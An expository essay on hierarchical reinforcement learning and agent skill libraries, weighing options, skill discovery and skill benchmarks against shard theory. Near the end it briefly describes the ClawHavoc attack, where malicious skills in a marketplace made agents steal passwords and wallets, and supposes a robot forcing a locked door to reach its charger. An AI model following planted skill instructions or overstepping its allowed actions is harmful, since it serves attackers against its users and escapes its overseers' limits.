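All of these rules for combining preferences assume that the agent already has its modules or skills. The definition of an option specifies what an option must contain, but not which options to build. In a grid of four rooms with 104 cells and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁴ (more than 10⁶²) policies that assign one action to each cell, even before considering where an option should start or stop. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem of constructing a useful set of options "option discovery". This is where research on options comes closest to shard theory's main claim, that training produces the agent's parts by itself.

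### Ways to find options

Many methods look for bottlenecks, which are states the agent has to pass through to get from one region to another. Suppose a doorway joins two rooms of 20 cells each. Every path between the rooms goes through the doorway, so it lies on the shortest paths for all 400 pairs of cells in different rooms, whereas a corner cell lies on very few shortest paths. An agent that compares states by this measure can make the doorway a subgoal and train an option to reach it. Another method compares successful runs with failed ones and picks out states that are typical of the successes. But the agent needs a map of the states, or several successes, before it can start.

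Spectral methods also use the connections between states. They represent the connections as a matrix and calculate its eigenvectors, each of which assigns a number to every state. In a long corridor, the numbers in one eigenvector increase from one end to the other. The agent trains an option on an artificial reward equal to the change in this number at each step, so the option learns to go to the far end. These options, called eigenoptions, help the agent explore because they take it a long way.

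Discovering options during training can cause trouble, however. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) examined this in grids of four and nine rooms. Agents that had eigenoptions from the start reached the goal sooner in nearly every layout when they learned the options' values than when they used the options only to explore. When agents had to discover the options as they went, learning the values still helped in most runs, but a few runs went much worse. In one of these, the agent got close to the goal and then another option carried it away. A badly chosen option does more damage than a badly chosen action because it lasts longer.

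Skill chaining works backward from a goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, and it also learns from which states this option usually succeeds. Those states become the subgoal of the next option, and the agent keeps adding options until the chain reaches back to the starting point. Before it can build the chain, the agent must have some other way to reach the goal.

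These methods all push options to differ by giving each one its own subgoal or artificial reward. Agents can even learn distinct skills with no task reward. In shard theory, ordinary reward and credit assignment are supposed to be enough to form distinct shards, without these additions. The closest comparison is therefore a method that learns options from task reward alone.

### The option-critic

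*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced such a method. The designer chooses the number of options, and the agent learns each option's policy, termination function and value in each state. The high-level policy usually picks the option with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random.

The agent doesn't learn initiation sets; every option can start in any state. Bacon and colleagues describe this as perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. In their four-room experiment, all the weights started at zero, so the options began identical and only chance could make them diverge.

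Bacon and colleagues prove two theorems about how to adjust the parameters to increase the agent's return. For the option policies, the result is the ordinary policy gradient, except that the agent's situation includes which option is running. If an action turns out better than the option's average in a given state, the option becomes more likely to take that action there. The return includes rewards received after the option ends, so each option is trained on the agent's overall return and not on a goal of its own.

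For the termination functions, the important quantity is what the agent can expect when it arrives in state s′ with option *o* running:

U(o, s′) = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′)

The option stops with probability β, and the agent then chooses again, which is worth V. Otherwise the option continues, which is worth Q. Suppose the corridor robot is running its charging option and enters a cell where continuing is worth 7 and choosing again is worth 9. If β is 0.3, the expected value is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.6. If β were 0.4, it would be 7.8. The update therefore raises β, by an amount that depends on the gap between 7 and 9. If continuing were worth more than choosing again, the update would lower β. The update is a learned version of the interruption check, which compares the same two values.

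In early experiments, the agent with options recovered faster than flat agents when the goal in the four-room grid moved after 1,000 episodes. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as subgoals. With eight options, the method also beat DQN, a flat agent, on three of four Atari video games. In Seaquest, one of these games, an agent with only two options learned to use one for moving up and the other for moving down.

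### Why options collapse

Bacon and colleagues also found that options tended to become shorter during training. They expected this, because an agent can always behave optimally by choosing single actions. An agent that chooses well at every step gains no extra reward by keeping an option running.

The update also shortens options. In the basic version of the option-critic, V is the value of the best option, so Q can equal V but never exceed it. An option's probability of stopping therefore rises whenever another option has a higher estimated value, and it never falls. Suppose two options are both worth 10, but the agent's estimates fluctuate by 0.1. The running option becomes more likely to stop whenever its estimate is the lower one, and nothing reverses this when its estimate is higher. After enough fluctuations, both options stop almost everywhere. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan,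 Dabney and colleagues, 2019) also attributes part of the collapse to noisy estimates.

V can instead be the average value of the options that the high-level policy might choose, as in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). An option that is better than average then becomes less likely to stop. This allows a different failure, in which one option takes over the whole task. An option that happens to do well early runs more often and gets more training, while the others hardly improve. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), training on reward tends to suppress the worse option before the agent has explored it adequately. Several options may also become nearly identical.

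When options shrink to single steps or one option takes over, the agent becomes a flat agent again, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out. The underlying cause is the objective. A collapsed agent can earn as much reward as any other, so further training on reward doesn't restore its options. The study instead attributes the problem to incorrect training settings, which do affect how quickly and in which direction options collapse.

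### Remedies

As a remedy, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the difference Q − V, so that an option became more likely to stop only if it was worse than the alternative by more than this margin. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justified the margin. Choosing an option takes computation, so the paper penalizes the agent by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches. If the running option is worth 9.99, the best is worth 10 and η is 0.02, the adjusted difference is 9.99 − 10 + 0.02 = 0.01. This is positive, so the option becomes less likely to stop.

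Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Without the cost, the probability of stopping in Harb and colleagues' Atari agents quickly rose to 100 percent. With it, an agent playing Amidar, a game about covering a grid of paths, kept the same option along a stretch of path and stopped mainly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction. The cost also affected scores:

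| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A cost of 0.02 gave the best score in every game, but at 0.03 much of the gain in Asterix and Hero disappeared. These agents counted only the immediate cost of a switch. When agents also counted the cost of future switches, the results were more erratic, with a Hero score of 0 at a cost of 0.005 and 19,745 at 0.03. The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to find it again for each task. A flat agent with a similar network scored higher than the 0.02 agents in every game except Amidar, but the comparison is inexact because its games began from different starting positions.

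Harutyunyan and colleagues used reward to train only the option policies. They trained the termination functions to make each option end in as few different states as possible, as measured by the entropy of the end state. An option that ends in any of four rooms with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0. Low entropy makes an option's outcome predictable, which is useful for planning.

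The test environment was a four-room grid where the goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. The high-level policy received the goal's location, but the options did not. The options learned to end in small regions and behaved differently from one another, and the agent learned faster than agents with a deliberation cost. The deliberation-cost agents' options mostly ended up stopping everywhere or never stopping, and in a separate planning test they were only slightly more useful than single actions.

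Other remedies reward differences between options directly. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* adds a reward for options whose policies differ and a new termination objective, and reports options that are diverse and relevant to the task. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) also trains termination for diversity, using a model that predicts, from an option's start and end states, which option was running.

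Collapse was still a problem in 2025. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists options that dominate or switch at every step among the main obstacles to wider use of the options framework. Its method rewards the agent for varying its choices, and the paper reports much better results than strong baselines on simulated locomotion. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution as an open problem.

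*When Do Options Help?*, from September 2026, calls the earlier remedies stopgaps because they keep options from collapsing without removing the cause. That description fits the deliberation cost better than it fits Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, whose termination functions don't use reward at all. But all the remedies add a preference that the task reward lacks, whether for longer options, predictable endings or variety.

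### More options without better ones

Adding options to an option-critic agent often improves its performance, but that doesn't necessarily mean the options have specialized. *When Do Options Help?* tested the effect of adding options in the four-room grid. In a version where each step carried a penalty, agents needed an average of 963 steps to reach the goal with one option and 117 with eight. Agents that had to choose an option again at every step improved about as much, from 963 to 123, so the improvement didn't come from keeping options running.

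The actual cause was that, with the original training settings, a small early success could fix an option's behavior almost permanently. If four actions are equally likely and one turns out 0.008 better than expected, a single update raises its probability from 25 percent to about 70 percent. The option soon stops selecting the other three actions, so it cannot learn whether they are better. The study calls this policy necrosis. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states.

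Adding more options didn't fix these problems. With eight options, each was still wrong in about 59 percent of states, but the chance that all eight were wrong in the same state was about 4 percent, so the high-level policy could often pick one that happened to be right. Still, in 43 percent of states it picked a wrong option when a right one was available.

A much simpler repair worked as well as adding options. In a version where the only reward was at the goal, the agent took a random action 10 percent of the time during the second half of training. With a single option, this repair cut the average number of steps from 307 to 55, and all 350 runs improved. With eight options and without the repair, the average was 56.

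Redundancy complicates any search for shards. Suppose a researcher finds several circuits that favor the same action, and performance falls when all of them are disabled. The circuits could be shards that grew out of different kinds of reward, or spare copies that compensate for one another's errors. To tell which, the researcher would have to check whether the circuits are active in different contexts.

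### Shared weights

The option-critic proof assumes that the option policies and termination functions have separate parameters. Harb and colleagues extend this assumption to the high-level policy, and *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) repeats it for the options and their terminations. The assumption holds when the agent stores everything in a table, because each option has its own entries.

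Deep networks usually violate the assumption. In Bacon and colleagues' Atari agent, the image passed through three convolutional layers and then a layer of 512 units. The option policies, termination functions and option values all used that last layer's output.

If one of these shared units responds to walls, an update that makes the charging option turn at walls may change that unit. The cleaning option might then turn at walls too, or stop in different places, even though it wasn't running during the update. The gradient for the option policies ignores such side effects, because its derivation treats the termination functions and the high-level policy as fixed.

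Harb and colleagues summed the gradients from all the parts, so an update to a shared weight reflected its effect on stopping as well as on acting. But their high-level policy depended on value estimates trained for accuracy, not directly for return, so the updates still left out some of the side effects. Klissarov and colleagues cite later work that extends the theory to options with shared parameters.

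Options can collapse without shared weights, since the argument about fluctuating estimates applies equally to estimates stored in a table. Sharing weights lets the training of one option alter the others, which may make it harder for them to stay distinct, but it also lets an option with little practice use features that the network learned while running other options.

If shards exist in deep networks, they would face the same conditions. Udell allows for shards that share all their feature detectors. In that case, a reward for getting juice could change a detector that the baby also uses when reaching for toys. The same update would strengthen the juice shard and alter the toy shard, so even shards formed by different rewards might not develop independently.

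### What collapse implies for shards

Shard theory expects reward to produce separate influences without any pressure toward separation. The option-critic starts with separate, labeled policies and a high-level policy that chooses among them, yet training on reward still tended to erase the divisions. It seems even less likely that reward would create divisions in a network that starts with none.

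Defenders of shard theory can reply that the option-critic's options are interchangeable because they can all start in any state and all train on the same total reward. Shards are supposed to form around different rewarding events, which happen in different circumstances and call for different behavior. The robot has to respond differently to dirt and to a low battery, and a network that can't tell these situations apart will lose reward. Reward therefore favors telling situations apart, even though it doesn't favor distinct options.

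The reply is right that an agent whose options have collapsed could still fit Pope and Turner's description of shards. If one option takes over the robot's whole task, its policy may still contain one set of computations that responds to dirt and another that responds to a low battery. If options shrink to single steps, they lose the commitment that made them useful, but a shard has no termination function and competes at every step anyway.

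However, the reply only shows that shards could form. A network that responds correctly to both dirt and chargers doesn't need a separate set of computations for each. It might learn a single estimate of how much reward lies in each direction, and a single tendency to move in the direction with the highest estimate. This would produce the same behavior, but only the detectors would be specific to dirt or charging. Reward alone doesn't favor one arrangement over the other, so the outcome would depend on which is easier for the network to learn.

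The evidence from options is mixed. The two Seaquest options became different under task reward, but they divided the game by direction of movement rather than by what earned points. In Khetarpal and colleagues' experiment with a simulated runner, the agent kept an option for moving forward after the reward changed only when it had interest functions, which the designers had added. The two rewards came one after the other, which makes the experiment a harder test than a task in which both remain available.

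Having several goals probably helps, as it may have in Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid with eight goal locations. But it doesn't necessarily produce one option per goal. Wan and Sutton point out that if an agent has more tasks than options, the best options are stretches of behavior that several tasks share. In one of their examples, four goals lie in the same room, and a single option that takes the agent into that room serves all four.

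A child who goes to the kitchen for juice, for snacks and for company could learn in the same way. Getting to the kitchen might be the most distinct part of the child's behavior, and all three rewards would reinforce it. By Pope and Turner's definition, that part would belong to three shards. Someone who divided the child's network by function would find a part that gets the child to the kitchen, but might not find a juice shard.

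## Skill libraries and how a skill is picked

Getting to the kitchen is useful whether a child wants juice, snacks or company. Engineers often store a behavior like this once, in a skill library, for the agent to use for many purposes. They must decide how to store skills, how the agent finds the right one, and how to add or revise them.

The cleaning robot could store its charging skill in four ways:

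- As a separate network that has learned only to charge.
- As a label that tells a shared network to charge.
- As a program that drives to the charger and docks.
- As text, such as a page of instructions for a language model to follow.

An engineer can delete the charging program without affecting the cleaning program, unless one calls the other. When "charging" and "cleaning" are labels for what a network does, they are harder to separate, because the weights that produce charging also help produce cleaning.

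### Learning skills before there is a task

Some agents learn a library of labeled skills before anyone gives them a task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential method for this, DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a label *z* at random and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the label from each state the agent visits. The agent's reward is higher when the discriminator gets the label right, so the agent learns to visit different states under different labels.

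The method maximizes

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S) = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

Here S, A and Z are the state, the action and the label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On the right-hand side, H[Z] is largest when all labels are equally likely. Subtracting H[Z | S] favors states that reveal the label. The last term favors actions that are as random as possible for each label. A skill that acts randomly remains recognizable only if it stays far from the states other skills visit.

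In practice, the agent gets this reward for each state *s*:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q(z | s) is the discriminator's estimate. Suppose the corridor robot has two labels, each with probability 0.5. In the corridor cell the discriminator can't tell which label the robot has, so q is also 0.5 and the reward is 0. If the robot goes left with one label and right with the other, the discriminator becomes certain, and the reward is log 1 − log 0.5, or about 0.69. The robot learns to reach both the dirt and the charger, though neither brings any reward of its own.

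In simulation, DIAYN produced a two-legged "cheetah" that could run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but not in a straight line. On two classic control problems, some skills solved the task without receiving its reward. Eysenbach's group also picked the best skill for a benchmark and trained it further on the real reward. That skill learned faster than a network trained from scratch.

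DIAYN also avoids a form of collapse seen in options that learn from task reward, by sampling every label equally often throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to sample each label. It sampled the more diverse skills more often, so only those improved, and it soon used only a handful.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that, outside special cases, maximizing mutual information produces at most as many distinct skills as there are states, so extra labels only produce duplicates. The four-room grid with 104 cells could therefore yield at most 104 skills, although as many as 4¹⁰⁴ policies might each be best for some reward.

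The proof is a counting argument. At the optimum, every skill in use must be equally far from the average of the states that all the skills visit. Each new skill therefore adds a condition on that average, and once there are as many skills as states, the conditions determine it completely.

The same analysis also shows that each skill is the best policy for some reward. Taken together, the states the skills visit are the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward, provided the agent can adapt in an idealized way that practical algorithms don't match.

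Another weakness is that once the discriminator is always right, the agent gains nothing by making its skills more different. Two skills could be just two slightly different poses, and *COLLIE* (2026) notes that maximizing mutual information may lead to static behaviors. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a newer class of methods that replace mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which keeps growing as skills move further apart. Other methods don't try to discover every skill from scratch. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), for example, first trains an encoder on reference motions, then has the agent imitate and discover skills in parallel.

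*UpSkill* (2026) also applies the original idea to language models. It uses mutual information to make a model's answers to a problem vary in a controlled way, and connects this objective to the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct.

### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds a library of programs for an agent that plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation and writes a program for it. The system runs the program and returns any errors to GPT-4, which tries again. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task, and if it has, the system adds the program to the library. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

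The library stores each skill as a program and files it under an embedding of the program's description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For a new task, the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best and gives them to GPT-4 without running them. GPT-4 then determines what to do and can build on these programs in the next one.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent with and without its library, with three runs per condition. Wooden and stone tools took about the same number of rounds either way, but iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the agent with the library made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. In a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without. It succeeded in all 12 runs with the library and 11 without,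 so the main benefit was speed.

Voyager's library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of these 12 runs with the library and in none without it.

A skill library is of limited use to an agent that can't tell what to attempt next or whether an attempt has worked. Replacing the sequence of proposed tasks with a random one cut the number of different items the agent found by 93 percent, because some tasks were too hard out of order. Removing the check for success cut it by 73 percent.

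### Skills written as text

Many current language-model agents use Agent Skills, a format from Anthropic in which each skill is a folder of files. The main file contains a name, a short description and then instructions, and the folder may also hold scripts or reference material. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent loads a skill. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, first shows the model only the names and descriptions. If the model decides that a skill applies, it opens the rest.

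*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such skills, defines a skill as (C, π, T, R) and compares it with an option. C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is its policy and T is its stopping condition. These correspond to an option's three parts, except that C and T can also depend on the agent's current goal. R is an interface with a name, inputs and outputs that lets other programs call the skill.

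A text skill fits this definition only loosely. Its description plays the role of C, but the model has to interpret it, and no mechanism makes the model stop at the end of the instructions. Unlike a running option, a text skill doesn't take control when its file is opened, because the text is only one input to the model, which may ignore it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose skill included an instruction to settle a total in US dollars. All the orders were in euros, so the agent decided that no conversion was necessary and failed the task.

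Whether such skills help depends heavily on who writes them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight domains, from finance to natural science, with human-written skills for each general type of task, and used automatic tests to decide whether the agent succeeded. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

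For three of these combinations, the experimenters also had the model write its own skills. One session wrote them without solving the task, and a new session then tried the task with only those skills. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
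| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The middle column doesn't show that the models wrote bad instructions. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the experimenters examined, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. Claude Code sometimes used up the run writing skills before it could finish the task. Some of the skills were worse than the human-written ones, though. For example, one for measuring vital signs by radar left out a cross-check that the human-written version included. Stronger models have come out since.

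Tan and colleagues found that skills written by models helped much more after revision. On the same 87 tasks, the first drafts made little difference, with success rates from 5.7 points below to 2.3 points above those with no skill. The models then revised the skills after failed runs, up to five times. A separate judge labeled each instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run, so that the model could tell a wrong instruction from one it had ignored. After revision, success rates were 22 to 25 points higher than with no skill.

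Part of this gain may come from the extra attempts, since revision stopped at the first success. Tan and colleagues revised and scored each skill on the same task, so the result doesn't show that the skills would help with other tasks.

Giving an agent more skill text doesn't always help. In *SkillsBench*, tasks with one to three skills improved by 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more improved by only 10. On 13 of the 87 tasks, human-written skills lowered the average success rate. In some of these cases, the skill led the agent to abandon a simpler method that would have worked.

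### Finding a skill in a large library

Agents in *SkillsBench* rarely had trouble finding skills, but they didn't have to search a large library. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to 82 of the *SkillsBench* tasks. The share of relevant skills that agents opened fell from 73.6 percent with none added to 27.4 percent with 1,000 added, when agents opened no skill at all in about half of the runs.

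When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to choose skills from the library of more than 1,000, without doing the task, the models still picked 73.9 percent of the relevant ones. In a smaller test, replacing the irrelevant descriptions with blanks of about the same length raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18 to 63 percent. This suggests that the content of the irrelevant descriptions, more than the length of the list, interferes with the decision to open any skill.

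*Skill-Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in libraries of 10 to 30 skills, where in most failures the model used no skill rather than the wrong one. Success rates can hide this problem because a strong model can often succeed without the skill. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the chance of at least one success in three attempts fell only from 51.6 to 38.6 percent.

One remedy is a separate router that narrows the choice of skills before the agent starts. *SkillRouter* (2026) tests this with about 80,000 skills. The router can read each skill in full, while the agent usually sees only names and descriptions. But because the router chooses in advance, it may leave out a skill the agent turns out to need.

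A router also has to account for how skills work together. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) points out that skills that are each relevant to a task may not be compatible. For example, one accounting skill might convert every amount to dollars before adding, while another requires the original currencies. The router doesn't control what happens after the agent opens both, so the model has to resolve the conflict.

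### Robots with a planner and an action model

Two-level robot systems also separate choosing a skill from carrying it out. In Google DeepMind's (2025) system, a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, divides a task such as sorting waste into steps. It sends each step as an instruction in ordinary language to Gemini Robotics 1.5, which turns the instruction and camera images into movements. A newer planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, can work with any such action model and plan the next step while the robot is still moving.

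Planner steps such as "pick up the bottle" and "open the bin" go to the same network with the same weights, so they are not separate entries in a skill library. The instructions work like DIAYN's labels, except that there is no fixed list of them. Explicit skills can exist alongside this network, because the planner can also call functions that a developer has written (Byrne and Xia, 2025, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*). A developer can list those functions and delete any one of them.

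A planner can name an action that the lower network can't perform. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the action model's average progress score was 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.76 on tests with new instructions and 0.54 on tests with new actions, so the model evidently handles new wording better than new movements.

Other companies separate the levels differently. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) uses one model for both levels, which first produces the next subtask in words and then the movements. In Figure's Helix (2025), a slower network sends a faster one a list of numbers instead of words. An observer can read the subtasks in π0.5 but not in Helix, and the subtasks don't correspond to separate parts of the network that moves the robot in either system.

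### What an agent can do and what it wants

Most of these systems use a separate component to pick a skill, such as a planner, a router or the language model itself. A shard doesn't need one because its context activates it directly. Engineers can also inspect and edit a skill library in ways that may be impossible with shards.

| Stored as | Is there a complete list? | Can an engineer remove one item? |
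|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | Yes, unless other programs call it |
| Text file | Yes | Yes, though the model may know the procedure anyway |
| Label for a shared network | Yes | The label, but not cleanly the behavior |
| Instruction for an action model | No | Only by blocking the instruction or retraining |
| Shard | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A skill explains what an agent can do, while a shard is supposed to explain what the agent wants. Two robots could have identical charging skills, yet one might charge whenever it could and the other only on command. Examining the skill wouldn't reveal this difference. A robot might also favor charging so strongly that it tried to open a locked door to reach the charger, even though it had no skill for opening doors.

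Voyager stores its skills separately from its overall aim. The skills are programs in a library, such as one for making a stone shovel. The aim, "discovering as many diverse things as possible," is in the prompt for proposing tasks. Someone could change the aim without changing any of the programs. When AutoGPT received the library, it gained new abilities and kept its own goals.

The distinction is less clear for text skills, because their instructions can contain aims as well as methods. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack, ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that follows such a skill pursues the attacker's aim, even though its weights haven't changed.

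DIAYN raises a problem for Pope and Turner's definition of a shard. The computations behind the cheetah's flips seem to meet every condition: they are learned, influence its actions, become active in a particular context (when the label is present) and grew out of similar rewards. Yet it would be odd to say that the cheetah wants to flip, since it flips only when that label is drawn. A defender of shard theory could reply that the network does favor flipping while the label is present. But then the definition covers both abilities used only on command and motives that arise from the agent's own situation, and it needs a further condition to tell them apart.

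One way to look for the difference between a shard and a skill is to give an agent a skill without instructing it to use it. If the agent repeatedly finds occasions to use the skill, something other than the skill must be favoring the result. In a language-model agent, that could be a shard in the model's weights, which influences whether the model opens the skill's file. Once the model reads the file, the text enters its context and could activate other shards. Deleting the file would remove the instructions but leave any such shards in place, and the agent might then look for another way to get the same result.

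## Whether dividing control improves learned agents

An agent can always behave optimally by choosing single actions, so the only benefit of dividing control is more efficient learning or computation. To test for this benefit, researchers train divided and flat agents on the same task. OBELIX's modules beat a single learner in such a comparison, but they also received more frequent rewards.

A win for the divided agent could be taken as support for any of three claims:

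- Modular designs can help. An agent that engineers have divided into parts learns faster or performs better than a flat one.
- Training favors modularity unprompted. Reward produces separate parts in a network that nobody has divided.
- Capable agents are modular. An agent that performs well consists of separate parts, wherever they came from.

Shard theory depends on training favoring modularity even when no one designs it in. But in most comparisons, engineers divide the agent before training starts, so the results are direct evidence only about whether modular designs can help.

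### Better exploration

Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone tested the supposed benefits of options on small grid tasks in 2008. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that options helped the agent explore only if the experimenters used a great deal of knowledge about the task to design them. Most of the other benefits came from experience replay, in which an agent stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly. A flat agent with experience replay did just as well.

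Klissarov and colleagues cite the same 2008 study as evidence that unsuitable options can make exploration extremely bad. Suppose an agent chooses at random among four single actions and two options that each last ten steps. On average, it spends 20 of every 24 steps following an option. If the options always lead to doorways and the goal is in the corner of a room, the agent will spend most of its time in the wrong places.

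Nachum and colleagues ran a similar test with newer methods. They gave a simulated four-legged robot four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing a block aside to reach a target, and pushing a small block to a target in each of two layouts. In the best hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chose a nearby position every ten steps, and a low-level policy received a reward for approaching it. Over 10 million training steps, this agent did well on all four tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress.

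The hierarchy might have helped by making it easier to learn from experience or by providing better experience. To separate these explanations, the experimenters trained a flat agent on 70 percent its own experience and 30 percent the hierarchical agent's. The flat agent learned from the total reward over several steps at a time, since this doesn't require a hierarchy. It matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor, so most of the benefit came from better experience.

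The experimenters then looked for simpler ways to get such experience. In one method, they trained five policies on the task reward and picked one at random to control the robot for several steps at a time. This method matched the hierarchical agent on every task except pushing the block aside, even though the policies weren't chosen to suit the situation.

An agent that moves at random gets farther from where it started if it sticks with each behavior for several steps. After 100 steps, an agent that chooses left or right at random at every step is typically about 10 cells from its starting point, while one that chooses only every ten steps is typically about 32 cells away.

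These simpler agents had no hierarchy, but they still had several policies. Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues combined the policies into a single network with several outputs, and also when they combined the two levels of the hierarchical agent. Separate networks therefore had some benefit of their own, perhaps because training one policy no longer disturbed another. Nachum and colleagues studied agents learning one task at a time and did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned.

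### When discovery costs more than it saves

Hierarchy has a clearer advantage when an agent can reuse the same parts many times. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a task's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. Suppose a flat agent needs 1 million steps to learn each new task, and an agent with good options needs 400,000. If discovering the options takes 5 million steps, the agent with options uses fewer steps overall only after nine tasks. Using existing data or a pretrained language model can reduce the experience and computation needed at the start.

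Reusing skills can also limit what a robot learns. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn how to turn each handle, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push. If the robot can use only its skills, it may never find a movement that a flat policy could have learned.

Some of the better results for options come from agents that learn from many tasks. In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Şimşek (2024) collect short sequences of actions from successful runs on different tasks and group similar sequences. They turn a group into an option if it appears in many successful runs, occurs frequently and is spread across tasks. They tested agents with these options on several games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agents beat two flat methods and a version of the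 option-critic, both on levels like those in training and on less familiar ones.

Dividing a task can also introduce new errors. Zhao's *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an agent that breaks a task into subtasks and copes better with unfamiliar environments. But Zhao found that planners of this general kind often pursue subgoals that are impossible to reach. Training a separate component to reject such subgoals significantly improved several planners.

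### Thirty billion steps of NetHack

Hierarchical agents have usually trained on millions of steps, while flat agents routinely train on billions, partly because hierarchical training runs more slowly. Modern systems train on many copies of a game at once, but a hierarchical agent may be running different options with different rewards in different copies, which makes the copies hard to process together.

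*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) presents SOL, a method that uses one network for the high-level policy and all the options, with a label to select among them. This lets SOL process about 43,000 steps per second, compared with 1,200 for the fastest of four earlier hierarchical methods and 50,000 for a flat agent.

They tested it on NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon in which a successful run often takes tens of thousands of steps. SOL had two options, one with a reward for gaining points and the other with a reward for gaining health. The high-level policy's reward was the score, and it chose both the option and how long to run it. Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with three other agents:

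- a flat agent that learned from the score
- a flat agent that learned from a weighted sum of score and health
- a hierarchical agent that learned only from the score.

After 30 billion steps, or about two weeks of training, the three comparison agents had reached similar scores. SOL's score was clearly higher and still rising. The paper plots these scores but does not state the size of the gap. The result also held for two other NetHack characters. SOL's network had only 3 percent more parameters than the flat one, so the extra parameters are unlikely to explain its higher score.

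A constant reward for health discourages an agent from fighting, which lowers its health but also earns points. SOL could pursue health when it needed to and points the rest of the time. It used the health option more often when health was low, and 96 percent of the time at the lowest experience level, when its character was weak.

The margin is easier to see in smaller tasks. In one, the agent has 40 steps in a hallway with gold on one side and stairs on the other. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and the stairs are worth 20 but end the episode. Going straight to the stairs scores 20, as does collecting gold until time runs out. The best plan is to collect 8 pieces and then walk back to the stairs, for 28 points. This is difficult because an agent that turns back early collects less gold, and one that turns back too late misses the stairs. SOL came close to 28, while the other agents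 scored between 20 and 23.

Henaff and colleagues designed a G-shaped maze to test hierarchy, because flat agents could largely solve the standard mazes after enough training. In the new maze, the agent had to move away from the goal before approaching it. SOL succeeded about 70 percent of the time, and the other agents never did. The advantage of hierarchy therefore depends on the task.

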